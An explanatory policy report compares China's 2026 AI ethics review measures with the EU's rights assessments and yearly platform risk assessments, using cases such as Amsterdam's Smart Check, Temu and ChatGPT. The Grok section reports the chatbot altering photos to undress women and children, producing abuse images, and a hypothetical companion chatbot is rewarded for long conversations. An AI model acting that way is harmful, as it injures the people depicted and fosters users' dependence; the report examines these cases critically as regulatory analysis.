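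A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include both women and men, people from outside the committee's organisation, and experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation provides staff, an office and money, and must take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently.

An organisation that has no ethics committee, or whose committee can't do the job, hires a service centre. Provincial authorities and national ministries can set up these centres within existing institutions, and must supervise them. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reports that one of MIIT's research arms, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was preparing to open a centre that would both review AI and advise companies.

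### From application to decision

The head of the project applies with a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to follow ethical rules, whereas Stanford's panel asks for about one page. The plan describes how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, who is paying, and who is expected to use it and for what. The risk assessment includes measures to monitor and prevent harm and to respond to emergencies.

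In the general procedure, at least five members must attend the meeting, and the different kinds of expertise must be represented. Outside advisers can speak but not vote. A decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present, which means at least four votes.

The members concentrate on six criteria:

- human well-being, including whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks
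- fairness, including whether the training data and design guard against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation"
- control and reliability, including whether the system copes with extreme conditions and whether users can intervene
- transparency about the system's purpose, workings and risks
- accountability, including logs that let someone trace a fault to its source
- privacy.

The first criterion directs Chinese committees to consider the long-range effects of research on society, which American ethics boards are not supposed to consider. The measures give no weights or thresholds, so two committees could reach opposite verdicts on the same project. The measures also let a committee decide entirely from the applicant's documents, without testing anything.

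The committee has 30 calendar days from accepting the application to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse it, and can take longer over complex cases. Geopolitechs translates the request for changes as "approval after modification", which may lead English readers to think that a team can make the changes and start work. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), by MIIT's science and technology department (工业和信息化部科技司), describes it as revision followed by another review. The 2023 rules allow both procedures.

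An applicant who disagrees with the committee's decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the grounds sufficient, it makes a new decision within seven working days. Only the applicant can appeal, so the procedure cannot reverse a lax approval. Other people can report violations to the organisation or the authorities.

Two committee members can handle a case under a simplified procedure if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, if the team wants a minor change to an approved plan, or if the committee is following up a project that has not changed much. The case goes to a full meeting if either member has doubts or they disagree. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, or within 36 if government experts also have to review the project. The 2023 rules forbid using an emergency as an excuse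 to lower standards.

### The second review

Three kinds of development work need a second review by experts whom the government organises:

- "human–machine integration" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or guide "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

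After an organisation's committee gives a project initial approval, the organisation applies for expert review to the provincial authorities, or to a national ministry if it belongs to the central government. The review panel has at least five specialists in the field, plus experts in areas such as ethics and law. Panel members may not review a project that their own committee has approved. Within 30 days, the panel judges whether the committee followed the rules and assessed the risks reasonably. It can question the researchers, and it needs a two-thirds majority to approve or reject the project.

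The committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. The second review is binding in effect, because under the 2023 rules an organisation violates the law if it starts listed work without passing both reviews.

Article 26 contains a large exemption. Listed work does not need the second review if it is already subject to registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and those rules include ethics in the check. MIIT presents this as a way to reduce companies' paperwork.

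The exemption could remove much of the second category from the list. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's survey of Chinese AI rules, explain that services using recommendation algorithms must file them with the authorities and undergo a security assessment if they can sway public opinion or mobilise society. This test is nearly the same as the one on the list.

Whether the exemption weakens the review depends on how well the filing officials examine ethics. Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although the 37 articles contain no such requirement. If officials check only that the proof exists, the exemption replaces review by outside experts with a certificate from the company's own committee. Ethics review is also supposed to happen before development starts, while filing applies to companies that provide a service.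 It is unclear from the measures whether a company can skip the expert review by promising to file later.

### Follow-up reviews at fixed intervals

A committee must generally carry out a follow-up review of each approved project within 12 months, or within six if the project is on the list. The exemption waives only the second review, so the six-month limit still seems to apply to projects that use it. In the follow-up, the committee checks whether the team is keeping to its plan, its safeguards are in place and the risks have changed. It can demand documents, and can suspend or end the project.

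Between follow-ups, the project's head must also promptly report changes in risk, including those caused by changes to the plan or outside the project. After a major change, a listed project goes through both reviews again.

This combination of scheduled and event-triggered reviews is stronger than the requirements in the earlier cases, because a Chinese committee has a deadline even when nobody reports a problem. Canada's government tells departments to update their assessments on a schedule but lets them choose the interval, and Stanford requires no follow-up on researchers' promises.

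The word "generally" allows exceptions to the six-month deadline, however, and two members can do the follow-up if the project has not changed much. Under the 2023 rules, the committee can also adjust how often it follows up a project that went through the simplified procedure. Even six months may be a long time for a model whose abilities are growing quickly.

The measures also leave open when a project ends. Because they mainly cover research and development, a committee might decide that its job ends when the product goes on sale. The follow-ups would then stop just as the public started using the system, and any further checks would depend on the rules for that kind of service.

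### A companion chatbot, step by step

Suppose a private company wants to build a chatbot that befriends lonely people and learns what to say to improve their mood. The company's own committee first decides whether the project is on the list that requires a second review. The project clearly aims to affect emotions, but the rules don't define "human–machine integration". The term might cover only devices attached to the body, but the 2023 list has a separate entry for clinical studies of invasive brain–computer interfaces, which suggests a broader meaning. The committee could spare the company the second review by reading the term narrowly.

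If the committee reads it broadly, the project might go as follows. The dates and events are invented, but the time limits come from the measures and the 2023 rules.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | The committee accepts the application and has until 31 July to decide. |
| 12 July 2027 | The committee sends the plan back because the team wants to reward the model for long conversations. |
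| 15 July 2027 | The time for an appeal runs out. The team revises the plan instead. |
| 30 July 2027 | The committee gives initial approval. |
| 2 August 2027 | The province receives the application for a second review and has until 1 September to reply. |
| 3 September 2027 | The experts have approved the project. The committee gives final approval and work begins. |
| 3 October 2027 | The company's deadline for registering the project on a national platform. |
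| 15 November 2027 | The team gives the chatbot a long-term memory, and test users start talking to it for hours. The project's head reports this, and the committee suspends the tests. Both reviews start again. |
| 3 March 2028 | The latest date for the first follow-up if the November change had not happened. |
| End of March 2028 | The company submits its annual report on the project. |

If the committee had decided that the chatbot was not on the list, work could have begun on 30 July 2027, and the first follow-up would not have been due until 30 July 2028.

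The committee's hardest task is deciding how much emotional influence is too much, and the six criteria give it little guidance. On 30 November 2026 the science ministry published more specific guidelines for developers of intelligent robots. According to *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), a state television report carried by the local news site 中国宁波网, developers of companion robots should assess whether users will become attached, come to depend on the relationship and find it hard to leave. They should include a way to end the relationship, and must not optimise the robot for longer use or stronger attachment. The guidelines cover robots, but a committee could apply the same tests to a chatbot, and the ban on optimising for use or attachment would rule out the reward in the July plan.

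Other rules also apply once the public can use the chatbot. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes measures, in force since 15 July 2026, for AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction. Regulators could still act under those measures if the committee did stop its follow-ups at launch.

### What changed from the earlier texts

MIIT and other bodies consulted the public on a draft of the AI measures from 7 August to 22 September 2025. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), had the same intervals and almost the same list as the final text, and differed from it mainly in other parts.

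| | 2023 general rules | 2025 draft for AI | 2026 measures for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a committee | Organisations whose AI research is ethically sensitive | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Same as 2023 |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Possible ethical risks | Risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Risks from the expected application |
| Criteria for AI | One paragraph on data and algorithms | Five points | Six points, with well-being first and privacy separate |
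| Service centres | An idea to explore | Can review projects | Can review projects, but can't do both reviews of the same one |
| Checks that can replace the second review | Government approval and similar measures | Registration, filing or approval | Same as draft |
| Laws named for punishing violations | None | Law on scientific and technological progress | Also the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

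The final text is stricter about committees than the draft, which would have let an organisation argue that it lacked the prerequisites for one. It also bars a service centre from checking its own work.

The change to the risk assessment is a step backwards. Under the draft, a company building a model to discover medicines would have had to consider whether someone could use it to design poisons, which researchers have shown is possible. The final text would let the company assess only the model's use for medicine. A committee can still ask about misuse, but it would have to think of doing so itself. MIIT's explanation of the measures doesn't mention the change, although it lists deepfakes as one of the reasons for the rules, and deepfakes are mostly a problem of misuse.

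### The pilot and the missing figures

In May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot of the procedure in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI, according to *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. The report gave algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of AI's growing risks. Each province nominated one or two cities, which were to set up committees and centres, try out the procedure and help turn what they learned into technical standards.

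The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that each province had to conduct at least three expert reviews and that MIIT would check progress monthly. Three reviews can reveal an unworkable form or a missed deadline, but they are too few to show whether experts regularly catch problems that committees miss. The regions that perform best can expect publicity, favourable policies and funding, which gives officials a reason to report that everything went well.

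No results seem to be public yet. In late August, vice-minister Xin Guobin told a press conference that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews, but 成都商报's report of it, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026), contains no numbers. There seems to be no public information on how many AI committees organisations have registered, how many projects those committees have refused or suspended, or whether anyone has paid a penalty under the measures.

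China does punish AI companies under other rules. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the internet regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. This shows that the state can enforce AI rules at scale, but not that ethics committees are doing their job, because the campaign dealt with products already in use.

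The best available evidence about quality comes from medicine, where ethics committees are older. Liu Junrong, who directs a humanities institute at Guangzhou Medical University, said that committees vary widely in their ability to review and that researchers must follow the approved plan in substance, not only in form. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, also reports Liu's warning that accepting another institution's review should not mean going without review. The AI measures allow partners in a joint project to accept each other's reviews, so one weak committee could approve a project for all of them.

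Software may help committees that lack expertise. In July 2026 developers released a new version of Yijian, an AI agent system for ethics review, and extended it to AI projects, mainly in medicine. 央视新闻's state television report, *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026), gives no results from tests of Yijian's judgment. A committee that relied on Yijian would be assessing AI projects with an AI system it couldn't fully check.

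### The official case for the rules

Supporters argue that the measures turn principles into a procedure. Wu Qi, a researcher at the Chinese think tank Pangoal Institution, told Zhu that the measures would bring ethical oversight to the whole process of developing AI (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics in the technology industry, wants engineers to translate abstract principles into measurable indicators. That seems feasible for some kinds of bias but much harder for human dignity.

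The government also wants to keep the process cheap. Under the measures, it promises standards, training, shared datasets and testing tools, with extra help for small companies. Liang Zheng, a professor at Tsinghua University, told Zhu that regulation should leave room for careful innovation and accept failure. The promised support is a sensible answer to the worry that only the largest companies can afford ethics staff. But MIIT, whose job is to help the AI industry grow, now also leads the ethics reviews that may slow the industry down.

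The strongest argument for the measures is that a company can't lawfully skip the review. Axon's chief executive announced his plan to develop armed drones for schools without asking the company's outside ethics advisers. A company in China that did the same with its ethics committee would be breaking the rules, provided the project fell within their scope. The committee could also review the project again later and stop it, a power Axon's outside advisers didn't have.

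### Reviewers who work for the company

These powers belong to a committee inside the company whose project it judges. The project's head is the first to judge whether the work is ethically risky enough to need a review and, later, whether the risks have changed. The committee decides whether the project is on the list. A project can therefore avoid review by government experts without being seen by anyone outside the company except the committee's external members.

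American research ethics boards have a similar conflict of interest, but a company's committee probably faces more pressure, because rejecting a small firm's main product could put the members' colleagues out of work. Requiring outside members helps, but the rules don't set a minimum number or protect a member from dismissal after an unpopular vote. Hiring a service centre doesn't remove the conflict if the centre depends on fees from the companies it reviews.

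Under the 2023 rules, the authorities can punish companies that obstruct a review or obtain approval by fraud, and committee members who show favouritism or neglect their duties. However, the AI measures create no penalties of their own and rely on existing laws, as SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out. The organisation where a violation occurs is also usually the first to investigate it. If the organisation or its leaders are suspects, a higher authority investigates instead, but it must first learn of the suspected violation.

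Outsiders are unlikely to alert a committee to problems, because they see little of its work. The 2023 rules call for committees to publish their procedures, but neither text requires them to publish decisions, reasons or risk assessments. Members must also keep the technical secrets they learn. In Canada, someone refused a benefit can look up what the department claimed about its system. A user of the companion chatbot would have no right under these measures to learn that the committee had once suspended it, or why.

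The government could fix part of this with little extra work, because organisations already register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report on them every year. The science ministry could publish how many projects each committee reviewed, refused and suspended without revealing trade secrets. Provinces could also inspect a random sample of the projects that committees had judged not to be on the list. A committee that approved everything for several years would not necessarily be negligent, but inspectors could use the published figures to decide which committees to examine.

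### What "public order" protects

The measures treat risks to "public order" as a reason for review but don't define the term. A committee could use it to stop a tool that helps mobs organise attacks, or one that helps people criticise the government. The introduction to CSET's translation of the draft says the reviews confirm that technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Those are the translators' words, not the regulators', but Chinese committee members would have good reason to read "public order" that way.

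The list entry on public opinion has the same ambiguity. One company might build an app that collects residents' complaints about city officials and drafts petitions, while another builds a system that writes thousands of comments praising the same officials. Both can influence public opinion, so both should go to a panel that the provincial authorities organise. The panel would have an obvious reason to worry about the complaints app, but raising concerns about the comment system would be awkward because it favours officials.

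The entry could still limit the concentration of power in private companies. Canada's questionnaire and Stanford's instructions hardly mention the power a company has when it shapes what hundreds of millions of people read, whereas the Chinese rules include it on a short list of things that need extra scrutiny. But experts chosen by the state are unlikely to object when the state gains that power.

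## The European Union's rights assessments and yearly platform assessments

The European Union has created two duties to assess what AI does to people and society. The AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, how it could affect fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their risks to society every year. Unlike China's measures, neither duty gives a reviewer the power to refuse a project in advance.

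The duty to carry out rights assessments does not apply until December 2027, so there is little evidence of how well it will work. Platforms have been writing yearly assessments since 2023, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has fined two companies for doing them badly.

### Who must assess the effects on rights

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including school admissions, recruitment, welfare benefits, credit scoring, policing, border control and the courts. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using a listed system. According to the original text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as private hospitals or housing providers. It also applies to banks that score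 people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life or health cover.

Other deployers don't have to do a rights assessment. A private company that uses AI to reject job applicants is exempt, even though recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, while a city council using the same product has to do one. Deployers are also exempt when the system helps to run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The developer has other duties under the Act, but Article 27 applies to the organisation that uses the system, because the same product can affect people very differently depending on who uses it.

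The assessment must contain six descriptions. Amsterdam's abandoned welfare algorithm, Smart Check, would probably have needed an assessment, since the list covers systems that help a public authority judge who is eligible for benefits. The right-hand column shows what the city could have written.

| Article 27 requires | For Smart Check |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The first screening of welfare applications, before any investigation |
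| How long and how often it will be used | A pilot of a few months, covering nearly 1,600 applications |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Welfare applicants, including migrants, women and parents |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Needless investigations, and more wrong flags for some groups than for others |
| The arrangements for human oversight | One employee checks each flag, a second investigates and a third decides |
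| What the deployer will do if harm occurs | Who can stop the pilot, and how applicants can complain |

A deployer can complete all six honestly without running any tests. Amsterdam could have filled in most of the right-hand column before its pilot and still not have predicted the direction of the bias. Having to list affected groups might have prompted someone to check for bias against parents, which the city missed, but only if that person had already thought of parents as an affected group.

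Article 27 also leaves out the question of whether to build a system at all, which divided Amsterdam. Unlike Canadian departments, deployers don't have to explain why they need AI or what alternatives they considered. The Act's preamble encourages them to involve the people affected, but Article 27 doesn't require it.

### Notification and updates

The deployer must send the results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the AI Act. The deployer does not need the authority's approval to start using the system. A deployer can skip this step if the authority has allowed an urgent exception to the usual checks on high-risk systems, for example to protect public security.

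Public bodies must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU database. The public can read the summaries for systems such as Smart Check, but not those for police, migration and border uses, which are in a closed section. Someone refused a visa after an AI assessment would therefore be able to read less about the system than someone refused a benefit.

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on its own earlier assessment or on the supplier's. This could save a small town months of work, but the supplier has an interest in writing an assessment that reports no problems and that every customer can reuse.

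The EU sets no date for repeating the assessment. A deployer must update the information if it considers any of the six descriptions out of date. Canadian departments make the same judgment, but Canada also tells them to review their assessments on a schedule and lists changes that require a new assessment. If a supplier replaces the model behind a product, a European city using it might not update the information because it considers the process, the applicants and the oversight unchanged.

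The penalties are also uncertain. The Act, as passed in 2024, set an EU-wide maximum fine for deployers who break the rules on using high-risk systems, but that fine did not cover breaches of Article 27. Each country therefore decides what happens to a deployer that writes a careless rights assessment or none.

### The 2026 delay

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU passed an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including welfare and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

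Lawmakers who supported the delay drew on experience with the parts of the Act already in force, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects their stated reasons. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and some countries had not set up authorities to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what the rules required, and deployers in those countries would have had nobody to notify.

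Critics of the delay answer that governments are using these systems now. A rule that starts in December 2027 won't help someone whom an algorithm wrongly picks out for investigation in 2026. The argument about standards is also much weaker for Article 27 than for the rest of the high-risk rules, because the standards are mainly for developers. A city can write down whom its system will affect without a technical standard, but it needs accurate information from the supplier about what the system can do, and suppliers' duty to provide that was delayed too. A fair compromise would have been to keep the original date for public bodies and let them mark what they could not yet find out.

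The amending law also changed how the rights assessment relates to the older data protection assessment, which EU law requires of organisations whose use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A city with a welfare algorithm will usually have to do both. Originally, the rights assessment had to complement the data protection assessment. Under the amended *Article 27*, a deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy parts of it. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the easing of rights assessments among the amending law's significant reforms.

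This is sensible because it saves officials from describing the same database twice, but the deployer may treat the privacy assessment as the main document and add only a page about everything else. Smart Check's privacy reviewers approved it, while the Participation Council's strongest objection was that the city was profiling every applicant to catch a small number of irregularities. References also help the authority only if it receives the document cited.

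The official template matters because deployers must now submit a completed copy when they notify the authority. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, is supposed to write it. It was still in development in the summer of 2026, according to *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a guide by the software vendor Aona, and no final version seems to be public. If the template just has boxes for the six descriptions, most deployers will do no more than fill them in. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, the legal scholar Mantelero (2024) proposed the main elements of a fuller template two years before the amendment.

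### The Dutch trial of a longer assessment

The Netherlands has more experience with such assessments than most countries. After the childcare benefits scandal, its interior ministry commissioned a human rights assessment for algorithms from researchers at Utrecht University, who published it in 2021. In 2022 the lower house of parliament called on the government to make such assessments compulsory for algorithms that help evaluate people.

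In the Dutch assessment, officials first discuss why their organisation wants an algorithm. They then discuss the data and the algorithm, how staff will use the results, and finally which fundamental rights the algorithm could affect. For each right, they work out how seriously the algorithm would interfere with it, whether the algorithm would achieve its purpose, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the benefit justifies the interference. People from different professions are meant to answer together so that, for example, lawyers and data scientists hear each other's doubts.

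The Utrecht researchers then guided fifteen trial assessments at Dutch public bodies and published their lessons in 2024. Fifteen trials are enough to show where officials get stuck, but finding out whether the assessment leads to better decisions would require comparing these projects with similar ones that didn't use it. These officials also had help from the assessment's designers, whereas a small town completing the EU template in 2027 will probably have to do it alone.

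In the last part of the Dutch assessment, an official has to say whether catching a few faulty applications justifies the intrusion on everyone else, which is the issue in dispute in Amsterdam. But the people answering work for the organisation that wants the algorithm. Amsterdam went ahead with Smart Check after assessing its effects on human rights.

### The yearly assessment of the largest platforms

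The DSA places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates them and supervises them directly. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises the duties. Companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" four kinds of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content
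- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being.

The risks can come from the design of the service, from "related systems" such as algorithms, or from how people use the service. This scope is much broader than that of Article 27. For example, a platform has to consider how its recommendations affect an election, even if every user is content with them.

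Under Article 34, a company must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any new feature that is likely to have a critical impact on its risks. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks, for example by changing the design, testing the algorithms or improving moderation. Under Article 36, the Commission can require extra steps in a crisis, such as a war or a pandemic. Article 37 requires an independent audit every year at the company's expense. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will act on each recommendation or explain why it won't.

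The company publishes the assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the audit, and may remove confidential information first. Outside researchers can also apply for internal data to study systemic risks, a right they don't have in any of the earlier cases. This allows people other than the company and its paid auditor to look for evidence.

European platforms must complete an assessment every year and whenever they add a major new feature, which is similar to China's follow-up reviews. But a Chinese committee can refuse a project, while a European platform only has to send its assessment to the Commission and can launch the feature the next day.

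### What the published reports contain

The assessments for 2026 came out late in the year. For *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched them with a database they had built, before all the companies had published. They found that most companies rated AI as an emerging threat in 2025, and a year later considered generative AI across all kinds of harm. Google added risks about unhealthy relationships with chatbots and about people who turn to AI while thinking about suicide.

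Official guidance also influenced the reports. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat, for example, added the risk that criminals would recruit children through its service. Companies can evidently identify new risks when they repeat the assessment each year, at least when a regulator has described those risks first.

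The figures in the reports are harder to use. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this covers all the synthetic videos on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 95% of them if there were 80 million, but less than 10% if there were 800 million.

The audits have an effect only if the company or the Commission acts on them. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The rating is an encouraging sign that an auditor can be independent of the company paying it, but two negative opinions did not change the policy. Scott and Jahangir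 caution that the documents measure companies against the DSA's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe.

A case against Meta suggests that a company can assess the same risk every year without doing much to reduce it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures who appeared to have made money from an investment. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four yearly reports. Meta can still reply, and the Commission may change its finding.

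### Fines for a poor assessment

The Commission imposed its first three fines under the DSA between December 2025 and July 2026. The table also shows some of its unfinished cases.

| Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue checkmarks and other transparency failures | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Temu | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine, May 2026 |
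| AliExpress | Poor assessment and reduction of the same risk | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
| X | Grok's features | Investigation opened January 2026 |
| TikTok | Addictive design, and feeds that repeat harmful content | Preliminary findings, February and November 2026 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding, December 2026 |

The Temu case is the most useful for judging future AI assessments because the European Commission explained what was wrong with Temu's assessment. The Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and it did not properly consider how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread them.

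The Commission had evidence that didn't come from Temu. A testing organisation bought products from the site on the Commission's behalf, and a very high percentage of the chargers it selected, including phone chargers, failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. In the earlier cases, no regulator or panel had tested a company's forecast like this and then fined the company for getting it wrong.

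Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that AliExpress called its fine disproportionate. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so the Commission could have fined large companies more. A company can also settle by making binding commitments before the final decision.

But enforcement is slow. The Commission opened the Temu case in October 2024 and fined the company 19 months later. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to put things right, which includes a risk analysis specific to the platform and reliable measures of whether its safeguards work. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026), Temu has four months from then to produce an interim assessment. The replacement for the faulty 2024 assessment will therefore arrive about 28 months after the case began.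 AI models change faster than chargers, and a company could replace its model several times in that period.

The fines have also become part of a political dispute. The Commission accepted X's proposed changes in July 2026 (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026), but X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. The US Justice Department applied in September to support X (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Courts have so far sided with the Commission in several disputes over which companies the strictest rules cover, including cases brought by Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando, though both have appealed.

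### Grok and the missing assessment

Grok is an AI chatbot built into the social media platform X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to alter it. Many asked it to undress women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users created and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse this way.

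The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes two possible failures. The first is that X did not properly assess and reduce the risks from Grok, including illegal images, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. The second is that X did not write a separate assessment of Grok's features and send it to the Commission before launching them. The law requires one if a feature has a critical impact on the platform's risks. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening a case does not prejudge the outcome.

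X has published three yearly reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. After examining the legal and technical links between the two, Vergnolle concluded that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X or a "related system". X could argue that the chatbot is a separate product, but Vergnolle's conclusion seems right for the version that caused the scandal, since people used it inside X and the images spread through X's feed.

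In one of the reports, X also rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. To protect minors, the reports focused mostly on checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. Age checks don't protect a child whose photo an adult has uploaded. In its 2026 report, X acknowledged that AI features make it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly discussed images made elsewhere.

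The Temu decision gives a rough standard for what a decent assessment before launch would have contained. X would have needed evidence about its own feature, which testers could have gathered in an afternoon by asking Grok to undress consenting adults in test photos. It would also have needed to estimate how often users would try the same thing, and "nudify" apps had already shown that demand was high. It would have had to consider how its design could spread the results, since a user could make an image in a public reply and thousands of people could see it within minutes. With this information, X could have blocked such requests, limited the feature to a small group or left it out.

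This was foreseeable. Image editors are made to alter pictures, and the misuse was already common, so Collingridge's dilemma is no excuse. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

Sending the Commission an assessment beforehand might not have stopped the launch, because X could have written a few pages calling the risk low, as one of its yearly reports did for child abuse material in general. But the Commission would have known about the feature in advance, could have asked questions, and could have ordered urgent temporary measures once the images appeared. It would also have had X's signed forecast to compare with what happened.

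The case was still open in early December 2026, and no preliminary findings about Grok seem to be public. If it takes as long as the Temu case, a decision will come in August 2027. The EU law that delayed Article 27 also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules like this or should enforce the ones it has. For this harm, the ban is a better tool than assessment. Assessment is useful when people disagree about whether something is dangerous or how to make it safer, and a yearly report isn't needed to decide that chatbots shouldn't generate undressed images of children.

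### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brought it under the yearly duties in its own right. It is the first AI chatbot on the list, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

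The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search function, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unclear whether the duties also cover the many conversations that involve no search. If two voters ask ChatGPT which party has the better housing policy, it might search the web for one and answer the other from its training. The effect on both voters could be the same, but on a narrow reading OpenAI would have to assess only the first conversation.

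Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system", a term that may also decide the Grok case. If the Commission lets X leave Grok out of its assessment, OpenAI could reasonably expect similar treatment. If the Commission decides that a platform must assess every AI system it builds into its service, the first ChatGPT assessment should cover far more than search.

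Even the narrow version would include subjects that AI developers seldom cover in their own safety tests. OpenAI will have to consider how ChatGPT chooses and ranks its sources, and whether its answers take readers away from news publishers. It must also assess the advertisements it has begun selling in ChatGPT in Europe, and publish a record of them. Researchers can apply for data to check OpenAI's claims. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries harm the variety of news media.

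The first audit can take up to a year and OpenAI then has three months to publish, so the public may not see the first assessment until the spring of 2028.

### One use, or a whole continent

The two duties produce very different documents.

| | Rights assessment (AI Act) | Platform assessment (DSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders and some insurers | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
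| When | Before the first use, then when the deployer considers it out of date | Every year, and before a feature with a critical impact |
| What it covers | People affected by one use of one system | Rights, elections, public debate, health and safety across the EU |
| Who checks it | A national authority receives the results | A paid auditor, researchers and the Commission |
| What the public sees | A summary, for most public bodies | The report and the audit, with some parts removed |
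| Maximum fine | Depends on the country | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The organisation that writes a rights assessment is close to the people affected. A welfare office knows its applicants and how a wrong decision would harm them, so it can describe those effects better than a Commission official in Brussels could. But the office has no reason to look beyond its own use of the system. If 200 cities buy the same system to judge benefit claims, none of their 200 assessments has to mention the supplier's power over all of them. The platform rules don't cover the system because it is neither a platform nor a search engine. The AI Act sets separate duties for the general-purpose models on which such products often run, but those duties fall on the model's developer.

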